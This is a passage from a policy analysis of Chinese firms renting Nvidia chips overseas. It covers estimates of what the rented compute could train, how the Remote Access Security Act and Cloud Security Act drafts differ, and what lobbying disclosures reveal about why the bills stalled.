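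Kimi K3 also prompted an official attempt to map the rental market. A few days after Kratsios's post, which he had not coordinated with the Commerce Department, the enforcement arm of BIS began to review how Chinese AI companies reach Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were compiling one list of countries with black markets that ship chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies legally use chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for an enforcement office.

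By November, Chinese companies expected tighter rules. Some had contacted overseas data centres about reserving Nvidia capacity, and a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same, according to three people cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

### What 2,300 or 15,000 chips could train

Tan reports a doubt about whether individual rentals are large enough to matter. INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model, meaning adjust one that already exists, but were "orders of magnitude fewer" than it would need to train a new one. A rough calculation can test this:

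**training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds**

The calculation requires several assumptions:

- **Speed:** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from a research group that tracks AI computing, lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts a B200 at about 2.5 times an H100. Many developers train with 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed, to about 2.47 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The GB200 and B300 are close enough to the B200 to use the same figure.
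- **Utilization:** The chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.
- **Time:** They run for 90 days without interruption, or 7,776,000 seconds.
- **Use:** Every chip works on the same training run.

For INF Tech's chips, this gives 2,300 × 2.47 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. For 15,000 chips, it gives about 1.2 × 10²⁶. Training with 8-bit numbers could as much as double these totals, and running the cluster poorly could halve them.

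Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, is a useful comparison because the company published the details needed to estimate how much computation its training took. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model uses 32 billion parameters (its internal numbers) to process each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter used, which gives a total of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

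Kimi K3 is larger, with 104 billion active parameters according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The table includes a hypothetical model of that size trained on as much text as K2, and two models from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known training run.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 2,300 chips | Time on 15,000 chips |
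|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 15 days | 2 days |
| Model of Kimi K3's active size, with K2's amount of text | 1 × 10²⁵ | 7 weeks | 8 days |
| Grok 3 | More than 1 × 10²⁶ | At least 17 months | At least 11 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7 years | 13 months |

Tan's claim is right for the largest models. Training Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 65,000 chips, 28 times as many as INF Tech rented. The gap has probably widened since. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest training run a year after Grok 4 would need more than 300,000 chips for 90 days.

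But a company can build a strong model without the largest training run. INF Tech's chips could have trained Kimi K2 in about two weeks. They might also have trained a model of Kimi K3's size in a few months, even on much more text than K2 was trained on. A developer would need more computing power for experiments and later stages of training.

In theory, the chips linked to Tencent could match Grok 3's minimum in under three months, but Datasection's chips are divided between Osaka and Sydney, and splitting one training run between them would be difficult. The contracts last three years, though, and in that time 15,000 chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly three times as many as Grok 4 used. A deal of INF Tech's size is too small to produce a frontier model through computing power alone, but a deal of Tencent's size may not be, and a large company can sign several.

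### The total, and what is missing from it

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated how much computing power Chinese companies rent by adding up reported projects, assigning each a range of possible sizes and allowing for undiscovered deals. It then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from those ranges. The median was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. If one B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the median equals about 410,000 B200s, six times as many as a 90-day training run on the scale of Grok 4 would need.

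INF Tech's and Tencent's chips together come to about 43,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of ChinaTalk's median estimate. Much of the rest depends on larger projects whose size is uncertain, above all a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk put all the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and a companion article in ChinaTalk reached nearly the same total by working backwards from what Chinese models need. This agreement gives some support to the total but less to the rented share, because an opposite error in another category could offset an error in that share.

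*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets wider bounds of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from reported rentals. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted, among other things, the chips of companies that do not rent them out and those reserved for American AI labs. This left 9 million that Chinese companies could conceivably rent. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range.

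ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this computing power for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This is not very convincing. The chips in a training run have to exchange data with each other quickly, but they can do so inside one data centre in Malaysia. Engineers in Beijing would only have to wait a fraction of a second longer. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly already train models in Malaysia. Latency is a better reason to doubt that a company could combine rented chips in several countries into one run.

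Smuggling is a separate category in these estimates and may be smaller than renting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range overlaps so much with ChinaTalk's range for rentals that smuggling could be the larger of the two. They can also be hard to tell apart from outside, since both may begin with a legal shipment to Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. Servers that Malaysian data centres kept and rented to Chinese customers would not appear in either figure.

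Public evidence also rarely shows what a customer does with rented chips. A customer can use the same servers to train a new model one month and to answer users' questions the next, and may rent them through an intermediary such as NauNau Japan rather than directly from the data centre's owner.

The largest unknown is how much computing power Chinese companies rent inside the United States. Nearly all documented cases are abroad, but American companies own most of the world's rentable AI chips, and a Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia would leave no export record. The cloud providers may know who these customers are, but King is not aware of any that share the figures with the public or the US government. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what percentage of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

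## What the bills would have done and where each one stopped

Members of Congress proposed two responses to these rentals. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence when a foreign customer uses a restricted chip over a network. The Cloud Security Act, which dates from June 2026, would only let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about customers they suspect of misuse. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the House versions of the Remote Access Security Act, and their wording changed considerably between 2024 and 2026.

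No version of either bill would by itself end any chip rentals. Latham & Watkins explains that the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to require licences, but BIS would still have to write regulations setting out which items need one and how it would judge applications. The bill sets no deadline for those regulations and does not require BIS to issue them, although Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, said in the House debate of January 2026 that it "demands that the administration act". Even if Congress had passed the bill at the first attempt, Chinese companies could have kept renting chips until BIS issued a rule.

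### The definition of remote access

The bill adds remote access to the three kinds of transaction that the Export Control Reform Act already covers, so a great deal depends on how it defines the term. Lawler introduced the bill in its current numbering, H.R. 2683, on 7 April 2025. In that text, which appears in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), remote access has four elements:

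- a foreign person gets access to an item;
- the item is subject to US jurisdiction;
- the access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
- the person is somewhere other than where the item is.

A second clause added "any other form of access" that the Commerce Secretary chose to specify in regulations.

According to Latham & Watkins, BIS generally understands US jurisdiction to include everything inside the United States, US-made items anywhere in the world, foreign-made items with enough US content, and certain foreign products that depend directly on US technology. A chip in Virginia can therefore qualify, and so can an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and installed in Indonesia, whoever owns the data centre. The bill would give BIS one power that covers both.

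"Foreign person" is also broad. A Canadian graduate student in Boston who logs into a computing cluster in Virginia would fit the April definition, although BIS would have little reason to regulate the student. But the 2018 act does not count a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person, so a Chinese group might try to rent through an American subsidiary. That would not help much if the engineers logging in were in China, since they would be foreign persons themselves.

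The text the House passed, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), drops the clause about other forms of access and adds two conditions. One is that the Commerce Secretary must determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Because this condition is part of the definition, logging into a chip does not count as remote access until the Secretary has made that determination.

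This condition is not hard to meet, because "could" requires only a possibility. The text also refers to the use of the item without mentioning the particular customer, so the Secretary might be able to make one finding for a whole class of chips. The 2018 act already exempts BIS's decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face.

The bill's other new condition is that the access happen "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". This probably makes the bill more lenient, because BIS can generally impose civil fines for export violations without proving fault. Under the April text, a provider might have broken the rules even if it had checked its customer carefully and been fooled by forged papers. Under the House-passed text, the definition would cover access only if there was at least negligence.

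The condition is awkwardly drafted, though. Grammatically, it applies to the foreign person's access, but customers almost always log into a cluster on purpose. In practice, the dispute would be about how careful the provider had been. BIS would need to decide whose negligence counts and which know-your-customer checks are enough to avoid negligence.

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor from Washington State, described the bill to the House as narrower than its text. He told members that remote access meant access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea or China, including Hong Kong and Macau. He said the bill was aimed at uses such as surveillance with spyware, training AI models that could enable weapons of mass destruction, and tools for cyberattacks. Neither the list of countries nor the list of uses was in the House text, but both closely resemble the Senate bill, which Baumgartner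 may have had in mind. If the House bill became law, BIS could follow his description when writing its regulations, but the text would not require it to.

### New powers for BIS

Much of the rest of H.R. 2683 inserts "remote access" into the 2018 act where the act lists exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The most important insertion is in the section that sets out which transactions the President is to control. Another extends the licensing procedure to remote access. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), the changes would let BIS regulate remote access, issue licences for it and impose penalties.

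The sponsors talked mainly about AI chips, but the power would cover far more technology. Latham & Watkins thinks BIS could apply it broadly or only to certain items, customers or uses. The 2024 version mentioned quantum computers. In theory, BIS could even restrict the use of ordinary servers to store surveillance footage, if it first found that this use could pose a serious risk. AP found Hikvision and Dahua advertising something closer to this than to AI training.

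An earlier draft covered cloud providers less explicitly. In May 2024, Lawler proposed adding the measure to the annual defence authorization bill, and the House Rules Committee published his text as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36* (2024). Several of its provisions mentioned only the person who remotely accesses an item. In many of these places, the 2025 bill added "including the provision thereof" or similar words, which makes it clearer that the company selling the access is also responsible. BIS can find and fine a cloud provider much more easily than a customer in China.

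The House-passed text has a section on consulting Congress that the April bill lacked. The Commerce Secretary would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees informed about any planned regulation. The briefings, classified if necessary, would cover the security risk, how the rule would address it and how it might affect the US economy, but the committees could not veto the rule.

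### Penalties

The bill extends the penalties in the 2018 act to remote access without adding new fines or prison terms. Under that act, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can fine civil violators up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or up to twice the value of the transaction.

If BIS required a licence for a rental like Datasection's $800 million Sydney contract, and treated the whole contract as one transaction, the maximum fine for going ahead without a licence would be $1.6 billion, twice the contract's value.

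BIS could also ban a violator from using or providing remote access to controlled items. A ban might hurt a company that sells computing power over the internet more than the fine would. The House-passed text states that its definition does not lower the level of intent required for a criminal conviction. A careless provider would therefore risk a fine or a ban, but its managers probably would not go to prison.

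### The narrower Senate bill

Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced S. 3519 on 17 December 2025. Their announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), presents the bill as an extension of existing export controls to remote access through cloud infrastructure. The bill has the same name as Lawler's but covers less. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, it would apply when:

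- the customer is a "foreign person of concern", meaning a government, company or individual from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or from another country on an existing list of adversaries;
- the customer is outside the United States;
- the service is infrastructure as a service, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it;
- the Commerce Secretary finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

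Such risks in the bill include offensive cyber operations, surveillance with spyware, and AI models that could help someone design weapons of mass destruction. Congress Docket's summary lists these as examples, so the Secretary could probably act on other serious risks.

The Senate bill would pose no risk to the Canadian student. Its restriction to infrastructure as a service matters more. Under NIST's definition, the customer of such a service rents processing, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. Someone who sends questions to a finished AI model does not do this, so S. 3519 would probably not cover the Azure OpenAI services that the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute wanted to buy. The House text might, but it is debatable whether sending questions to a model counts as "access" to the chip it runs on.

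This restriction might also leave a way around the law. Some cloud companies offer managed services, in which the customer brings its data and the provider supplies the software that trains the model. NIST puts these services in a different category, platform as a service. A Chinese developer might be able to use one to train a model on restricted chips without renting infrastructure in the bill's sense.

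Intermediaries are less of a problem. Tencent reportedly gets its chips through two Japanese companies, neither of which would be a foreign person of concern. But both the House and Senate bills apply based on who has access to the item, and that would be Tencent. The provider would have to know who the end user was.

S. 3519 also accommodates the cloud industry more. Before issuing a rule, the Commerce Secretary would have to discuss with Congress how it would affect the competitiveness of US cloud companies. The department would also have to hold a public roundtable with industry and then, within a year of the bill becoming law, publish a report on lowering compliance costs, protecting privacy, speeding up licence reviews and working with other countries.

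McCormick argued that the bill was necessary because BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone trained a model on advanced chips remotely. The claim was too strong, because BIS could already require licences for some dangerous end uses. BIS also wrote its own rule in November 2026 without waiting for the bill.

### The Cloud Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and John Moolenaar of the House China committee introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. As Gottheimer's office explains in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), US law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government. A provider that suspects a customer of working for a foreign adversary therefore takes a legal risk if it reports what it has seen. The bill would allow providers to make such reports to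 the Commerce Department.

Reporting would be voluntary, but Moolenaar said in the same press release that the bill "will require them to protect their products" by verifying who their users are. Gottheimer's office describes no such requirement. Moolenaar's committee says in *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that the bill would give providers the tools to flag suspicious behaviour and report misuse.

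The bill would not require a licence for any rental, although both press releases present it as a way to close a loophole in the chip controls. Most renting was still legal in June 2026, so a provider that reported a Chinese company would often be reporting a lawful customer. The reports might still uncover weapons-related work, which the rules already prohibited, and they would give officials some information about rentals inside the United States, where the public evidence is weakest. They would not produce a reliable total, because providers could keep quiet about their Chinese customers.

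### One rental under each text

INF Tech's rental of Indosat's chips in Indonesia is a good test case because the facts are fairly simple. The table shows whether BIS could require a licence for this rental if each text became law, and how a different customer or service would change the answer. Wherever the answer is "yes", BIS would still have to issue a regulation before it could require a licence.

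| Text | INF Tech rents the servers | A French company rents them | INF Tech uses a finished AI model that runs on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 2683, April 2025 text | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| H.R. 2683, House-passed text | Yes, after a finding of serious risk | Yes, after a finding of serious risk | Debatable, and only after a finding of serious risk |
| S. 3519 | Yes, after a finding of serious risk | No | Probably not |
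| Cloud Security Act | No | No | No |

The three versions of the Remote Access Security Act differ little in the case that worried Congress most, since each would let BIS stop INF Tech's rental. Baumgartner gave a nearly identical example in the House debate, in which a Chinese firm wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre and the Commerce Department requires a licence because it has found a risk. The changes in wording matter more to cloud providers and to their customers from countries such as France, who want assurance that a law about China will not apply to them.

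Indosat's servers would probably count as a cloud under S. 3519, even though a single customer takes whole racks of them, because NIST's definition of cloud computing includes systems that serve only one organisation.

The Cloud Security Act would do little even to provide information about INF Tech, because the restriction it lifts is in US law and Indosat is an Indonesian company. The bill is better suited to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which Gottheimer's office gives as examples.

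### AP's four attempts

AP counted four failed attempts since September 2024, the latest "just last month", but did not name them. S. 3519 and the Cloud Security Act cannot be among them, because both came after the story. Three of Lawler's proposals in congressional records are likely candidates, but the fourth attempt remains uncertain. The table shows how far each proposal had got when AP published its story.

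| Proposal | Stage reached | Who did not act | One of AP's four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the 2025 defence bill, 30 May 2024 | Lawler submitted it to the House Rules Committee | Unclear | Probably not, because it came before September 2024 |
| H.R. 8152, 29 April 2024 | The House passed it in September 2024 | Senate Banking Committee | Almost certainly |
| H.R. 2683, 7 April 2025 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 | House leaders, who had not scheduled a vote | Probably, but it was still pending |
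| Amendment to the 2026 defence bill, 2 September 2025 | Lawler submitted it to the House Rules Committee | House Rules Committee | Probably, because it fits "just last month" |
| Unidentified attempt | Unknown | Unknown | Needed to make four |

The dates and stages in the table come from official texts and bill-tracking sites. The last column is inference.

Lawler introduced **H.R. 8152** in April 2024, and the House passed it that September. Tan's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment describes it as part of a larger package of legislation on China. POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act* (2024) lists its last status as referral to the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, so H.R. 8152 died in early January 2025. The Senate had less than four months to consider it, and an election fell during that time.

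**H.R. 2683.** Lawler reintroduced the bill in the next Congress. *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously* (2025), a press release from his office, lists ten cosponsors, five from each party. The committee approved the bill on 9 April 2025, two days after he introduced it. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists no further action for the next nine months.

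If this attempt was one of the four, AP was wrong to call it a failure. The bill had stalled, but the House could still take it up until the end of 2026, and passed it in January 2026. Lawler then thanked Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise for helping to bring it to the floor. This suggests that the bill had been delayed largely because House leaders had not given it floor time, though it does not explain why they waited.

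In September 2025, Lawler also tried to attach the measure to the defence authorization bill for 2026. His text, which the Rules Committee published as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), already contained the definition the House later passed, including the negligence standard and the finding of serious risk. So Lawler had accepted the narrower wording at least four months before the House voted on it. The change may date from April, when the Foreign Affairs Committee amended H.R. 2683 before approving it.

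The Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may debate on a bill of this kind. *House Report 119-255* (2025), published on 9 September, lists the only amendments members could offer. The one amendment with Lawler as lead sponsor would give honorary veteran status to former members of the Cadet Nurse Corps. His remote access amendment is not listed under his name, so the committee evidently did not allow a vote on it, though the report does not explain why.

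Leaving it out was not unusual. The committee allowed 298 amendments, according to *Review* (2025) in Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security legislation. The committee's own report numbers the proposals up to at least 1,145, so it allowed only about a quarter of them. The committee's Democrats forced recorded votes on 14 motions to allow other amendments, but none of the motions concerned remote access.

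The committee allowed an amendment granting federal recognition to the Lumbee Tribe of North Carolina, so the fact that export controls have little to do with a defence bill probably doesn't explain the decision. The list doesn't show whether cloud companies had objected, whether the leadership preferred to pass H.R. 2683 separately, or whether the export control amendment was a low priority.

Lawler's first defence amendment would supply the missing fourth attempt, but he submitted it on 30 May 2024, more than three months before the period AP described. A week later, Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed NDAA Amendments Could Increase Export Controls, Sanctions on China* (2024) listed a proposal to close the cloud loophole among dozens of China-related amendments. That proposal was almost certainly Lawler's.

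A better guess is that somebody tried to add H.R. 8152 to the final version of the 2025 defence bill, which Congress negotiated in the autumn of 2024. The timing would fit, and supporters of a stalled bill often try this route. But those negotiations are mostly private and may leave no public record of what negotiators rejected. AP could also have counted a Senate amendment, or treated two stages of one proposal as separate attempts.

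None of the proposals that can be identified lost a recorded vote before AP published its story. H.R. 8152 passed the only chamber that voted on it, H.R. 2683 cleared its committee unanimously, and the House never voted on the September amendment. If lobbyists stopped these proposals, they probably persuaded a few people who control the agenda, such as a committee chair or a party leader, not to bring them to a vote. That would not have required changing any votes, and the voting record would look the same if the proposals had run out of time.

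## What the lobbying records show

Lobbying records show that technology companies and trade associations lobbied on the cloud bills, but they rarely show which side the lobbyists took, and never how much they spent on a particular bill. Public letters show some of these positions. In September 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a large trade association, told Congress that the Remote Access Security Act could hurt American companies and needed more work. ITI's opposition to the bill as written does not prove that lobbying defeated it. The evidence that lobbying defeated a proposal is stronger for the GAIN AI Act, which Congress dropped in December 2025 after both Nvidia and the White House had opposed it.

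### How lobbying disclosure works

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists, to file a report every quarter. The act defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying, including research and preparation. A lobbying firm reports its income from each client. An organisation with its own lobbyists reports its expenses, which should include what it pays to lobbying firms, so adding the two figures would count some money twice.

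On the official form, as used in a *Lobbying Report* signed by Kevin Richards (2025), the filer gives one good-faith estimate of the money for the whole quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The filer also chooses general issue areas, such as trade or defence. For each area, it lists the specific bills or issues, the chambers of Congress and agencies it contacted, and the people who lobbied and certain government jobs they used to hold. The form has no space for the filer's position on a bill, the names of the officials it contacted, or the amount it spent on each bill.

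A filer can choose to state its position on an issue. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025 lists "opposition to Patent Fine Proposal from Department of Commerce" among its intellectual property issues. But most entries in that filing name only a bill, a regulation or a general subject.

### One filing in detail

Nvidia's report for the first quarter of 2026 names the Remote Access Security Act in both its House and Senate versions. These are the main entries in the report, which NVIDIA (2026) filed on 20 April:

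| Part of the form | Nvidia's entry |
|---|---|
| Client | Nvidia, lobbying on its own behalf |
| Total expenses | $1,290,000 |
| Issue areas | Trade, energy, labour and competition, computers, defence |
| Legislation named | The Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the 2027 defence authorization bill, all under trade |
| Lobbyists | Five people, each listed in all five areas |
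| Contacted about trade | The House, the Senate, the Commerce and Treasury departments, and three White House offices |

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to care about both bills, so the Remote Access Security Act may not have been its priority.

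The $1.29 million also covers Nvidia's lobbying on energy, quantum computing and workforce development, so Nvidia could have spent anywhere from almost none to most of it on the Remote Access Security Act. The total may include more than federal lobbying, because Nvidia used an accounting method based on tax law, which can count lobbying of state governments and appeals to the general public.

The filing does not include what Nvidia's lobbyists asked for. Nvidia probably wanted to block or soften the bill, because it has said that the export rules allow Chinese companies to rent its chips "by design". But that inference rests on Nvidia's public statement, not the filing, since a company that supported the bill could have made the same entries.

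The lobbyists' former jobs suggest that Nvidia had good access to both parties. Stewart Barber worked in the first Trump White House, and Flynn Rico-Johnson worked for two Democratic members of Congress. Zachary Isakowitz worked until October 2023 as legislative director for Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. That committee approved the first version of the cloud bill in 2024.

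### What a count of lobbyists can include

AP based its count of more than 100 lobbyists on filings like Nvidia's, but from earlier quarters. In a filing from that period, covering July to September 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents American chip companies, listed H.R. 8152 among measures before the Foreign Affairs Committee. The House passed the bill during those months.

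The association reported spending $400,000 on three lobbyists working in nine issue areas, including visas for skilled workers, taxes and rules on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. A count of lobbyists who disclosed working on H.R. 8152 would include all three, however little time they spent on the bill.

The total also depends on whether one counts every lobbyist named in a filing or only those listed under the same issue area as the bill. The report that Richards signed in July 2025 names seven lobbyists, but only two appear under science and technology, where it lists H.R. 2683 next to the words "Tech Issues". AP did not explain which method it used.

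The US Chamber of Commerce named 33 people under budget issues alone in its report for the third quarter of 2025. An association that listed the cloud bill in an area with that many names could account for about a third of AP's number by itself.

Lobbyists also change employers, so a careless count over a longer period could include the same person twice. Isakowitz, for example, appears in the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2024 filing and Nvidia's 2026 filing. Automated searches can undercount. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, a tracking page for the bill, shows no lobbying on it, although the Semiconductor Industry Association had listed it. The tracker may have missed the bill because the association gave only its number.

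Most of the lobbyists in AP's count probably opposed the cloud bill or wanted changes to it, but the filings do not show how many. AP counted only tech companies and their trade associations, which leaves out most of the advocacy groups that wanted the bill to pass. The count can still include supporters, because tech companies do not always oppose controls. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, supported the GAIN AI Act, though they had less reason to support the cloud bill, which would regulate their own services.

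### What companies and advocates said publicly

The clearest industry statement came from ITI, an association whose 80 member companies include chipmakers and cloud providers. On 8 September 2025, it wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress that the Remote Access Security Act could undermine policymakers' AI goals by making US companies less competitive. It argued that Congress needed, "at a minimum", to refine the bill so that companies could implement the new requirements (ITI, 2025).

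ITI asked for more work on the bill but did not demand that Congress kill it. It acknowledged "some improvements" in a version by Senators McCormick and Wyden, and asked for a more specific definition of what BIS could regulate. Still, asking for more work can have the same effect as opposition if Congress is about to run out of time. ITI also noted that the letter gave its members' collective opinion and not any one company's position, so it does not show what individual companies such as Amazon or Nvidia wanted.

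The letter probably also identifies the attempt missing from AP's list of four. ITI mentioned that McCormick and Wyden had offered their version as amendment 3567 to the Senate's defence bill for 2026, which makes four attempts with H.R. 8152, H.R. 2683 and Lawler's House amendment. The timing also fits AP's account, since both defence amendments were under consideration in September 2025. The senators introduced the measure as a separate bill that December, which suggests they had failed to add it to the defence bill.

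A year earlier, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024), dated 18 September, had urged the Senate to pass H.R. 8152 quickly. Its six signatories came from five organisations and included Satya Thallam of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, two groups that work on AI policy. They described the bill as giving the Commerce Department "narrow and targeted authority", while ITI wanted a later version to be more specific.

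### Did lobbying defeat the cloud proposals?

If lobbying defeated the proposals, there might be evidence such as a changed vote, a deleted clause, a participant's account or a hold, which is a senator's notice to party leaders objecting to bringing a bill to the floor.

Lobbying probably changed few votes in the House. According to Quiver Quantitative, the House passed H.R. 8152 by voice vote on 9 September 2024, after setting aside 40 minutes for debate. It used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and is mostly for uncontroversial bills. A voice vote leaves no record of how each member voted, but opponents could have asked for a recorded vote and evidently did not get one. The committee vote on H.R. 2683 in April 2025 was unanimous.

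No senator has publicly acknowledged placing a hold on the bill, and nobody involved has publicly described a lobbyist persuading a particular lawmaker to stop it. Wyden and Smith spoke to the Associated Press about the industry's money, but only in general terms.

By 2 September 2025, Lawler had dropped the open-ended clause on other forms of access and added the finding of serious risk. These changes narrowed the bill, as ITI wanted. ITI sent its letter six days later, so the letter cannot have prompted them, but lobbyists may have raised the same concerns in private. Members of Congress or their staff could also have decided for themselves that the original was too broad.

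If industry pressure produced those changes, it weakened the bill but may also have made it easier to pass. The House approved the narrower text by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring.

There are several other possible explanations for the failures:

- The Senate Banking Committee did not act on H.R. 8152, and its chair could largely decide whether it would.
- Congress had little time and many other bills to consider.
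- The administration may have opposed the proposals.
- Lawmakers may have thought the bill was badly drafted.

The committee's control of the agenda best explains what happened to H.R. 8152 procedurally. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later example of the chair's power. In December 2026 congressional leaders wanted to attach three export control bills to the defence bill, and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed was Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chair. But control of the agenda does not explain the chair's reasons. One senator's views cannot explain everything, because Scott, a Republican, took over only in January 2025, and a Democrat, Sherrod Brown, chaired the committee when H.R. 8152 stalled.

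Lobbying could also have succeeded through the chair's control of the agenda, since lobbyists might have needed to persuade only the chair. ITI sent copies of its 2025 letter to Scott, to the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, and to the leaders of six other committees.

The crowded calendar matters most for H.R. 8152, which reached the Senate late. It also helps explain why the Rules Committee left out Lawler's House amendment, along with hundreds of others. The committee published its list the day after ITI's letter, which left very little time for the letter to affect such a long list. Earlier private lobbying could have mattered more.

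A lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the nine-month wait on H.R. 2683. The fast procedure that the House used in 2024 takes less than an hour of debate, so House leaders could have found time for the bill if they had considered it urgent.

There is little public evidence that the administration opposed the cloud proposals before AP's story. The Trump White House opposed the GAIN AI Act in the same period, so it may well have been unenthusiastic about the cloud bill too. But House Republican leaders brought H.R. 2683 to a vote in January 2026, which they would have been less likely to do if Trump had strongly objected. The Trump White House's position also could not explain why H.R. 8152 failed in 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

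The bill's wording changed substantially, which shows that doubts about the drafting were real. Their effect is hard to separate from that of lobbying, because companies often lobby by pointing out problems in a draft. Crowell & Moring warned that the bill could significantly disrupt the compliance work that cloud providers had built around BIS's old interpretation. A lawmaker could reasonably take that warning seriously even if it came from a lobbyist.

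Lobbying most likely contributed to the delays and the narrower wording, but there isn't enough evidence to say the bills would have passed without it. H.R. 8152 in particular could easily have run out of time even without lobbying.

### A better-documented case: the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other arms-embargoed countries. It covered only sales, so it would not have closed the cloud loophole. By early September 2025, senators had included it in the manager's package, a bundle of amendments to the defence bill, according to ITI, but they had not included the cloud amendment.

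Each side's position on this measure is much clearer than on the cloud bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Nvidia argued the measure would restrict global competition and was unnecessary, because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. The White House agreed with Nvidia and lobbied against the measure. Microsoft and Amazon supported it, since it would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers.

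The AI developer Anthropic also listed the GAIN AI Act in its report for the third quarter of 2025, when it spent $1.01 million on its own lobbying staff, according to the tracking service Legis1. A count of everyone who lobbied on the measure could therefore include both Nvidia's lobbyists and those of companies that disagreed with Nvidia.

On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke to reporters outside the office of House Speaker Mike Johnson. He also arrived that day to talk with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) is timestamped 12:50 p.m. Washington time that day, so negotiators had probably decided to reject the chip export measure before Huang finished his visits. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, confirmed that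 the text the House Armed Services Committee released a few days later left the measure out.

A year later to the day, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had championed the measure, questioned Huang about it at a televised Senate hearing. Banks said Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists" to fight his bill and had pressed him to abandon it. He asked why Huang now supported similar legislation. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, Faisal reports. He did not confirm or dispute the amount.

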